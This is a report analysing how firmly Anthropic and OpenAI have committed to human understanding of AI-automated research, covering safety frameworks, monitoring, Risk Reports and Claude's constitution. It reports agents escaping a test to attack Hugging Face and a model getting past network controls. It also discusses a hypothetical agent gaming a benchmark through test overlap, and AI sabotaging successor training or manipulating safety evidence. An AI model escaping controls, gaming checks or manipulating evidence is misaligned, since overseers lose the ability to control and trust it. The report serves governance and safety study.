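# What frontier AI developers have promised about human understanding of automated AI research

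## What would it mean for people to understand research done by AI?

Automated AI research is work that AI systems do to build and improve AI systems. It covers proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The largest of them now rely on automated research every day. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's in-house institute.

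People at frontier AI companies are still responsible for what they build, but they may not understand it. Several developers have made public statements relevant to this. How much those statements mean depends on what there is to understand, which is easiest to see by looking at the work itself.

### The stages of building a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts by computation, in a process called training, until the model gives good answers. Between models, researchers look for improvements. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, catalogued the tasks this involves because the standard American catalogue of occupations was not detailed enough to follow them. Coding agents are models that write and run programs over many steps with little help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how the company's researchers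 use these agents, applies Epoch AI's six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Deciding means choosing what to work on, what to drop and where to use computing power. People still make most of these decisions. Up to August 2026, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. Designing means turning an idea into an experiment, and agents have started to do some of this work. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

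Agents have the longest record in building, which means writing code and assembling datasets. In January 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used them mostly for this. Running means launching training jobs and watching them for faults. Agents at OpenAI now do much more of this than they did in January, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. At Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to a live incident in which tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours.

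Analysing results is harder to hand over, because it takes judgement about what a number means. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview, its best model in April 2026, proposed a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The last phase, communicating, means writing up findings, status and decisions, and agents do more of that too. They still need steering. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

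### One change to a training recipe

A training recipe is the set of choices that govern how a model learns, such as which texts it sees, in what order, and how much it adjusts after each batch. Suppose a company asks an agent to make training cheaper. The agent proposes moving the mathematical texts to the end of the run, tests the idea on small models, and reports that they reach the same test score with 2% less computation. A researcher approves the change, and the company uses it to train its next large model.

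The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real system. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, built autoresearch, a system in which an agent edits the training code of a small model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the edit, and starts again, according to the walkthrough *karpathy/autoresearch*. Fortune (2026) reported that twenty of the system's edits cut training time by 11% when Karpathy applied them to a larger model.

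The approving researcher would have to be able to say four things, and a person can be able to say any one of them without being able to say the others.

**Records** cover what the agent did: which lines it changed, which runs it launched on which data, and how many variants it discarded. The number of discarded variants matters because trying many variants can produce an apparent gain by luck. Suppose luck alone moves the measured cost of a run by about one percentage point (one standard deviation). If the agent tried 40 worthless variants and reported the best, that variant would show a gain of roughly two points by chance, which is the whole of the reported saving. A researcher who saw only the winning run couldn't tell that this had happened. Knowing about the other 39 would lead them to rerun the winner from new random starting values.

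**Reasoning** concerns why the agent made the change. Suppose the second run reproduces the gain. In its write-up, the agent explains that mathematics late in training improves the model's thinking. Its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it reasons before answering, might show that it actually picked the change because it had noticed how many mathematics questions the test contained. The code and the 2% gain would be identical in both cases. A write-up composed afterwards is weaker evidence of the agent's reasons than the chain of thought produced during the work, and even the chain of thought can omit the real reason for the choice.

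Understanding the **results** means knowing why the change works and where it would stop working. The small models may have learned more efficiently, or the texts that the agent moved may contain near copies of the test questions, so that the models had them fresh in memory. A person who understands the result can say which explanation the evidence favours, what would settle the question (for instance, a new test with unseen questions), and whether to expect the gain in a full-size model. Karpathy's edits carried over to a larger model, though still a fairly small one. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the best possible score, where two human researchers had closed 23%, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the small-scale scores alone.

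**Decisions** concern what the person is approving: which model will use the recipe, what other work will depend on it, and how hard it would be to undo. Reversing the change in a small experiment takes a minute. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that once a flaw has reached a finished model, the company has to retrain to remove it, and may never notice it. If that model then does research, the flaw also affects later work.

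A researcher can easily approve the change with very little of this understanding. They see that the code ran, the checks passed, the cost fell and a second run gave the same result. Approval might well be the right decision, but the researcher couldn't explain to a colleague why the cost fell.

Nobody can fully explain why large neural networks behave as they do, so a demand for complete understanding would have stopped the field years ago. Bodkin and colleagues propose a graded standard, which auditors would test in a meeting much like a thesis defence, with no AI help in answering. The people responsible need a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They need not explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field knows. No single person has to know everything, so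 long as someone responsible can answer questions on each important aspect and already had that understanding at the time of approval. This seems a workable minimum, but it requires the least understanding of why a result works, so it could miss a misleading gain like the one in the example.

### What monitoring, approval and statistics leave out

Three other things are often mistaken for understanding. One is monitoring by another AI. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reported in September 2026 that an automated monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research agents before it is executed, and that about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week reach a person. Such a monitor can stop an agent from doing something dangerous. But it would allow the recipe change, since moving some mathematics texts breaks no rule, and the researcher would know no more about the change than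 before. AI can also help a person understand, by finding the discarded runs or explaining unfamiliar code. The person has understood if they can afterwards give the explanation and defend it, but not if they have only received a verdict.

A person can also approve AI research without understanding it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Approval gives a person some control, but that control may not be informed. On the automation scale that Anthropic uses, AI "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person could do all of that without understanding the output. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI agents in research, gives a first-hand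 account of a similar shift. The researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on a longer chain of agent work than one person could inspect closely. The paper warns that people may end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

Published figures on automation, such as the share of code that AI writes, are useful for showing the public how much work has moved from people to AI, but they don't measure how much the remaining people understand. OpenAI's count of human interventions comes closest, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it cannot separate a researcher who read the code and spotted a mistake from one who saw a crash and asked the agent to try again. More data of this kind may not even settle how fast research is speeding up. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that its experts held such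 different assumptions about how AI research works that new figures might not resolve their disagreements.

### Whether understanding is necessary

Anthropic's June essay gives the developers' fullest case for caring about this. Favaro and Clark describe a future of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors with less and less human involvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) relays Clark's argument that each version of Claude might then come from the previous one with no human involvement. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Favaro and Clark fear that these rare cases could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". People might also fail to build the tools to detect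 this.

The essay also gives a more ordinary reason to value understanding. It describes good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It predicts that human review will become the bottleneck once people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. That bottleneck also gives a company in a race a reason to give up understanding.

The fear about compounding is a conjecture, and Favaro and Clark say they are least certain about this future. They allow that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed. There is firmer evidence for a more ordinary worry, that people will stop checking the work. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI code projects and found that by June 2026 reviewers were writing about a third as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024. Comments on other changes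 had also fallen by more than half. Public projects differ from company laboratories, and a reviewer may understand a change without commenting on it, so the figures show that these reviewers were paying less attention but only suggest that they understood less.

An opposing view, with considerable precedent in engineering, is that people can trust a result that passes its tests whether or not they understand it. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy to programmers, most of whom write in high-level languages and never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. This lets them build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. AI might similarly improve oversight, since agents leave logs and written reasoning that human researchers do not, they tolerate constant monitoring, and capable ones may make fewer mistakes. Anthropic calculated that an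 automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, which skilled engineers had missed. Some researchers go further and plan for AI research with no human inspection, though Bodkin and colleagues note that these researchers also regard its safety as unsolved.

The compiler analogy works less well for an agent that searches for a higher score. A compiler follows a published specification and gains nothing by passing a test in a way its makers did not foresee, but the agent will use whatever raises its score. This does little harm when the test nearly matches the goal. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a piece of training code that must still pass fixed correctness checks, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. If the checks are thorough, people can use the faster code without understanding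 every trick in it. The recipe change is different because it is meant to produce a large model that behaves well in situations no test covers. The wider the gap between what the test measures and what people want, the more their approval must depend on knowing why the result holds.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, seek both speed and understanding. They propose building AI specifically to do research with people, from picking the problem to analysing the errors, and expect this to be faster and easier to steer than full autonomy. The idea is attractive, but they argue for it without testing it.

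### Where promises appear, and how firm they are

Developers make their promises in several kinds of document. Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are published policies on severe risks. They often set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or disclose more. Roadmaps describe planned safety work, and Anthropic's Risk Reports periodically assess its models and safeguards. Other documents specify how a model should behave, including how openly it should show its work. Developers also make promises in essays, blog posts and remarks by company leaders, which can sound as serious as the formal documents but bind the company less.

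The wording of a commitment matters as much as where it appears. The table ranks commitments from firmest to weakest and illustrates each with an invented sentence about the recipe change.

| Grade | What the developer takes on | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | An obligation that holds in all circumstances | "We will not use a recipe change that none of our staff can explain." |
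| Conditional duty | An obligation that begins when a stated condition holds | "If our models can do a researcher's job, a named person will explain each recipe change before we use it." |
| Public goal | An aim, with no duty to reach it | "By next summer we aim to have a plain-language account of every recipe change." |
| Recommendation to the industry | A view of what all developers should do | "Developers should be able to explain how their training recipes came about." |
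| Description of present practice | Nothing about the future | "Our researchers review every recipe change." |

Real documents mix descriptions of current practice, recommendations, and commitments. In one post, OpenAI describes its present practice ("People still set our research priorities"), recommends that the law require companies to track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and accepts a duty to respond, if necessary by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk. None of these three statements obliges anyone to understand a research result. The duty to respond also depends on OpenAI's own finding, so an outsider would need to know what OpenAI had found to check whether it kept its promise.

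## What has Anthropic committed to?

Anthropic plans to keep central records of its important development work and have AI search them for problems, and it has promised to publish regular assessments of its models' risks. These statements appear in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety projects with target dates. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic last revised the roadmap on 19 October 2026. Neither document contains a promise that staff will understand the research their models do. Anthropic makes its most direct request for such understanding to the model itself, in a third document, Claude's constitution.

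### The policy's three columns

The core of the policy is a three-column table that lists capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans for each, and its recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic separates its plans from its recommendations because of a collective action problem. If one company paused to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Anthropic therefore says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations.

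Two of the four rows are relevant to automated research. One covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. The argument would probably combine code review, limits on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence about how the models tend to behave. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' behaviour and its monitoring in its Risk Reports.

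The other row covers automated research itself. Anthropic would reach this threshold, roughly, when its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or when automation had helped double the pace of AI progress. In October, Anthropic thought its systems might be capable of automation on this scale as soon as early 2027. The plans in this row include an "eyes on everything" project for monitoring development work, ambitious security research, and tests of Claude's behaviour that use interpretability (methods for examining what happens inside a model). Anthropic also intends to publish the status of these plans in its Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

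Although Anthropic introduces these plans with "We will", each is only as binding as its source. A footnote describes the middle column as an overview of commitments from elsewhere, with no separate plans. "Eyes on everything" is a goal in the Roadmap, while publishing Risk Reports is a duty in the body of the policy.

The policy's strongest statement about understanding is in the right column of the automated research row. Anthropic observes that at this stage AI systems might be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, and might be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence, including careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence that matters most. To meet that standard, people would have to know how the AI had reached its findings and whether those findings held up, so they could not approve a study just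 because its tests passed. The recommendation applies to research on whether models are dangerous, so it would cover an ordinary change to make training cheaper only if the change affected the assessment of that danger.

Anthropic also expects less of itself on automated research than on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. For misaligned systems, it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations, though it doesn't guarantee this. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which it could do while falling well short of its recommendations.

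An appendix turns the recommendations into duties in two situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, also delaying development if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation holds. In a close race between secretive companies, the duties may never take effect. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this commits it to very little.

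### What a public goal requires

Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so missing one does not break the policy. Anthropic must maintain a Roadmap, publish it with some redactions, and provide updates on whether it has met the goals. Each Risk Report must also cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals that Anthropic failed to meet. Anthropic would therefore breach the policy if it missed the "eyes on everything" deadline and left this out of the next Risk Report.

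Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. Anthropic is promising only to try, and it could still lower a goal for other reasons, such as changing its mind about which safeguards matter.

The argument for public goals is that they get work done that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Many of the projects need several departments to cooperate, and a published date gives each a reason to do its share. The Roadmap's record so far gives this argument some support. Anthropic finished one project, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, more than two months early. In tests on biological weapons safeguards, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. But in May, Anthropic moved the deadline for a security project from 15 May to 30 September to put the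 resources into other security work. In October, it retired its main alignment goal while it reconsidered what such goals should be.

Anthropic published its reasons each time, which counts in favour of its promise to grade itself openly. But the record also shows that a date in the Roadmap doesn't hold the company to much, since Anthropic can move it or drop the goal. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the Roadmap and Risk Reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a fair defence of describing plans as goals rather than commitments, though it leaves the reader with less to rely on.

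### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic wants its internal environment to be "intensively monitored and comprehensively understood" by 1 January 2027. Of its goals, this one comes closest to addressing human understanding of automated AI research. Anthropic's reasons include preventing theft and sabotage, keeping to Claude's constitution, and making sure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated training.

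Anthropic's first step is to establish comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities. It then uses AI to analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems as well as employees. In the policy, Anthropic also includes a search for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution.

Neither text names anyone who should understand the research, and AI is the only reader either one mentions. People would presumably receive whatever the AI flags, as they already do when automated monitors watch Anthropic's research agents. This would usefully alert them to suspected problems, but they might know nothing about the ordinary research.

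In the training recipe example, a researcher who looked for the 39 discarded variants could find them in complete records, but an AI searching for sabotage would have little reason to point them out. The records might not contain the discarded runs, because Anthropic doesn't define a "critical" activity and a short trial on a small model might not count as one. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the records will include each agent's chain of thought. Without it, they would show what the agent did but not why.

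Letting AI read the records first makes sense because there are too many for people to read carefully. Raj's figure is already roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, and complete records of development work would be larger still. Central records would also help people trace a flaw that surfaced months later, and AI could find the relevant runs. But the AI doing the analysis may share the faults it is looking for, especially if it is a copy of the model that did the research. Anthropic warns other developers that AI systems might manipulate evidence, but neither description of the project mentions a check on the AI that does the analysis.

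Anthropic has already tried something like the search for training data that conflicts with the constitution. It ran an oversight process on a representative sample of data and rewards from post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. According to Anthropic, the process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A recent second run also flagged nothing. These results could mean that the data was sound or that the process wasn't sensitive enough to find the problems. Planting known faults in the data and counting how many the process caught would help show which.

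By late November 2026, the Roadmap's list of updates included no progress on "eyes on everything". In a related security project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that make up a model. While building it, the company began signing all text that passes to and from its models internally, so that it can detect alterations. This could help with "eyes on everything" by giving readers more confidence that a log shows what a model actually wrote.

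The wording also leaves Anthropic some room on the deadline. In the policy, Anthropic plans to "achieve" an "eyes on everything" state, but the heading in its Roadmap uses the phrase "moving toward", so it could claim success in January with incomplete records. Later in the Roadmap, however, Anthropic lists the full state among the goals it expects to have achieved by the time its systems could automate research.

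### What Risk Reports must contain

The policy's firmest commitment is to Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report identifies how Anthropic's models could contribute to a catastrophe, presents evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, and describes the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must then assess the remaining risk, discuss whether it believes it has crossed any of the policy's thresholds, and, if it thinks the benefits justify the risk, explain why.

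The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. They also decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development. When the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board's members, must also approve it. Specific people therefore receive a written argument for what they are approving, which is more than the policy provides for any other kind of understanding. But the assessment covers whole models, so a decision to adopt one agent's training recipe would normally be far too small to appear in it.

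Reports cover every publicly available model. They also cover internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A developer might use its best model for research long before releasing it, and without such a rule the public might not learn of this.

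Anthropic doesn't define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous". An internal model could "lead" a lot of research, as Anthropic's automation scale uses the term, without being fully autonomous. Anthropic would then have to decide whether the model's risks were great enough to include it. The automatic rule might therefore not cover research that people still approve but no longer follow closely.

Research can also begin months before a report covers it. Each report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic published a report on 1 March with a coverage date of 1 February, and started large-scale autonomous research with a new internal model on 2 February, the next report might not appear until 1 September, seven months after the research began. In that report, Anthropic would have to explain how it had decided to use the model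 and whether the decision still looked reasonable.

Another rule should usually shorten the wait. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Anthropic may make that determination some time after the research starts.

Risk Reports also create a modest duty between publications. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. Suppose a report stated that a person reviews every training change an agent proposes. Anthropic could later end the review, but it would have to disclose this if ending it was a noteworthy change. The report's description would therefore bind Anthropic more than descriptions of current practice normally do, since they are usually the weakest kind of statement.

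Anthropic's reports don't currently have to include any measure of how well people understand AI-produced research, though Anthropic could include one under safeguards or other factors it considers material. A report could therefore meet every listed requirement without any information on whether the researchers who approved the work could explain it.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. In a passage on AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to keep its own work, and the models it helps build, legible to humans.

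Legible work is easier to produce than legible models, because nobody can fully explain a large neural network. In the training recipe example, legible work would mean writing code a colleague could follow, reporting all 40 trials, and mentioning that the texts Claude had moved might overlap with the test. For models, a modest reading is that Claude should prefer designs and training methods that leave the finished model easier for people to inspect. If a recipe used 2% less computation but made the resulting model's reasoning harder to follow, Claude ought to count that against the recipe, or at least tell the researcher.

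Anthropic supports this elsewhere in the constitution by asking Claude to be honest and transparent with those it works for, not to hide from legitimate monitoring, and not to sabotage work or secretly hold back effort. It gives this kind of safety priority even over Claude's other ethical values. Records and explanations are much more useful if the agent that produced them was not trying to mislead anyone. Legibility is an additional requirement, because an honest agent could still produce more code than anyone could follow.

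Anthropic's constitution accepts, however, that people can reasonably depend on an AI for information they can't easily verify, much as they do on a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability. This resembles the argument from compilers and raises the same question about research. People can judge an encyclopedia by its record of accuracy, but a research agent helping to build a new kind of model may have no comparable record.

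The constitution influences Claude through training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to generate training data, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, suggests that such a document may be better seen as a guide to raising a model than as a law for it to follow. He helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking only for himself. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals.

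The passage on legibility does not require Anthropic's staff to understand anything. An engineer who approves a change that nobody can explain does not violate it, though Claude may have done so by making the change. Even if Claude makes its work perfectly clear, people may not understand it, because the passage does not require anyone to read it.

It is also unclear which models the passage covers. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built solely for internal research might be one of these. But Anthropic plans to update the public text within 90 days of relevant deployments, internal or external, of models trained on a new version. This implies that it trains at least some internal models on the constitution. It also means that a research model could be in use for up to three months before the public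 sees the wording it was trained on.

Anthropic has promised to be open about how Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for instance in system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. It says that its automated alignment assessment measures adherence to the constitution and that it reports this for every model it assesses. But overall adherence is weak evidence of how legible Claude's research is, which depends partly on the reader. Running one of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose on a finished piece of Claude's research would test this more directly.

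### How firm each statement is

The table applies the five grades to the main statements in the three documents. An instruction to a model doesn't fit the scale, so the grade for legibility covers only what the company itself undertakes to do.

| Statement | Grade | What it would help people understand |
|---|---|---|
| Create central records of critical development work and analyse them with AI, by 1 January 2027 | Public goal | Records, and reasoning if the logs include it |
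| Hold safety analyses to very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI has manipulated them | Recommendation to the industry; could become part of a conditional duty if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its rivals have strong safeguards | Reasoning and results, in research on risk |
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Unconditional duty | Decisions about whole models |
| Cover internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Conditional duty | Decisions about those models |
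| Keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy changes | Conditional duty | Depends on the safeguard |
| Report missed Roadmap goals | Conditional duty | None directly |
| Have Claude keep its research, and the models it helps build, legible | Public goal for the company | Records, reasoning and results |
| Be open about where Claude departs from the constitution | Unconditional duty, in loose terms | Reasoning, in part |

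Anthropic can change or remove even its unconditional duties. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board can approve them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, and since early 2026 they have also been able to make informal inquiries first. An outside firm reviews compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. A complete, on-time report could pass that review even if nobody at the company could explain the research behind it.

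## What has OpenAI committed to?

OpenAI has promised to halt work on models that reach certain levels of danger, and to slow down or stop whenever it finds a risk unacceptable. Neither promise depends on whether people understand the research. The closest OpenAI has come to addressing human understanding is an aim its chief scientist set out in September 2026, to find ways for people to remain part of the process of AI improving AI.

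### The self-improvement category

The *Preparedness Framework* is OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The first concerns biological and chemical weapons, and the second concerns cyberattacks. The third is self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

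A model reaches OpenAI's High level of self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that surpasses human research scientists or by a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. At that rate, OpenAI would have built about three generations in the first three months, before it could be sure that the speed would last. Any early warning would have to come from someone's judgement that an agent had surpassed human research scientists.

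OpenAI has a general rule that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model rated High. Its only specific requirement for a High rating in self-improvement is a set of security controls. For a High rating in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The self-improvement category has no such requirement, which is odd, since a model that does AI research for OpenAI is used internally. OpenAI partly fills this gap with a rule that it may require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High in any category and could also carry out a long harmful plan without direction. The argument in such a report could be that the model shares human values, follows instructions, or works under oversight good enough to catch harmful actions, none of which requires a person to know why a research result holds.

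At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its reason is that research could accelerate until its current oversight practices no longer caught new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system. Version 2 doesn't specify how people would catch up with the research if they fell behind. OpenAI could still write a Critical standard requiring staff to be able to explain the research, but it would also have good reason to write one it could meet quickly, because it would have just halted its most important work.

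OpenAI's staff describe what a model can do in one report and its safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. As with Anthropic's Risk Reports, the people in charge see a written case about a whole model and would rarely see a single change to a training recipe. OpenAI applies this process even to agents it uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. But it promises to publish results only for "major deployments", and it doesn't say whether an internal research agent would count as one.

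OpenAI also reserves the right to loosen its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk.

### The rewrite announced in August

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed that a coming model, Astra, might already be Critical in cybersecurity. It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, but set no date. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, which it still had not updated, and set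 out the required safeguards in that post.

The promised rewrite doesn't seem to have appeared since. The *Safety* page on OpenAI's website lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI was still using the High and Critical ratings when it released a specialised cybersecurity model on 5 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from training to release. This is much the same ground as the promised rewrite, but OpenAI presented the post as an explanation of how it manages risk. Version 2 therefore appears to remain in force.

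Astra is the best available guide to what would happen if a model reached Critical in self-improvement, because the framework contains the same instruction to halt for both categories. With Astra, OpenAI went from preliminary evidence to published safeguards in under four weeks. If it handled self-improvement the same way, the public might not learn what the standard required until OpenAI announced that it had met the standard.

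OpenAI closes the August post by saying that its ability to "understand, align, and secure" its models must stay ahead of their capabilities. But its planned framework relies on monitoring, alignment and security, with no separate safeguard for understanding.

### The statements of 6 September

OpenAI published two texts about automated research on 6 September 2026. *Research acceleration* appeared under the company's name, and *An Alien Mind* is an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The table separates descriptions in these texts from promises, hopes and requests to others.

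| Statement | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the research priorities, judge ideas and results, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deployment | OpenAI | Description of present practice |
| OpenAI will respond to an unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it can't safeguard | OpenAI | Conditional duty |
| OpenAI plans to keep disclosing its progress towards recursive self-improvement | OpenAI | Public goal |
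| OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed" | Pachocki | Conditional duty, in loose terms |
| OpenAI will look for ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop | Pachocki | Public goal |
| Auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce safety standards for continued development | Pachocki | Recommendation to the industry and governments |

OpenAI's statement about what people do is the most reassuring but the least binding, because OpenAI could have agents judge results instead without breaking a promise.

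OpenAI's plan to keep disclosing progress is a little firmer, but it reserves the right to protect security and proprietary information and to change its approach as its measurements improve. It doesn't commit to any particular figure. The figures in the September post mostly cover how much agents do and how often they succeed, so OpenAI could keep publishing such data without showing whether researchers understood the work. In the same post, OpenAI announces an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This sounds much like the research assistant in the framework's High threshold, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether any model has reached High for self-improvement.

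Pachocki aims to find "ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". He includes this in the first of three priorities that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently set out. The same priority includes building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. OpenAI has set a date of March 2028 for the automated researcher, but no date for finding ways to keep people involved.

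OpenAI's aim of keeping people involved may well conflict with its pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Pachocki argues that OpenAI must focus on recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, although he does not think that greatly accelerating research is necessarily right for the whole field. He hopes that developers will voluntarily slow down until they share safety standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls part of this argument circular, since Pachocki's best reason for building smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. The position is at least coherent for one company among several rivals, and Anthropic reasons similarly when it recommends practices that it won't promise to adopt alone. But whether OpenAI can keep people involved then depends partly on what its competitors do.

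### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI has acted on its promise to slow or stop. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its performance on tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold. In September, after a model in training got past network controls, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

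All of them followed security failures or evidence of dangerous cyber skills. None began because researchers could no longer explain what their agents had found, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI would count this as an unacceptable safety risk. One of its new monitoring rules does treat not knowing as a reason to stop. When an automated monitor raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers suspected breaches of critical security boundaries. OpenAI hasn't proposed a similar rule for research, which might keep a change to the training recipe out of a large training run until someone could explain it.

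OpenAI's own data show a further limit on the promise. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

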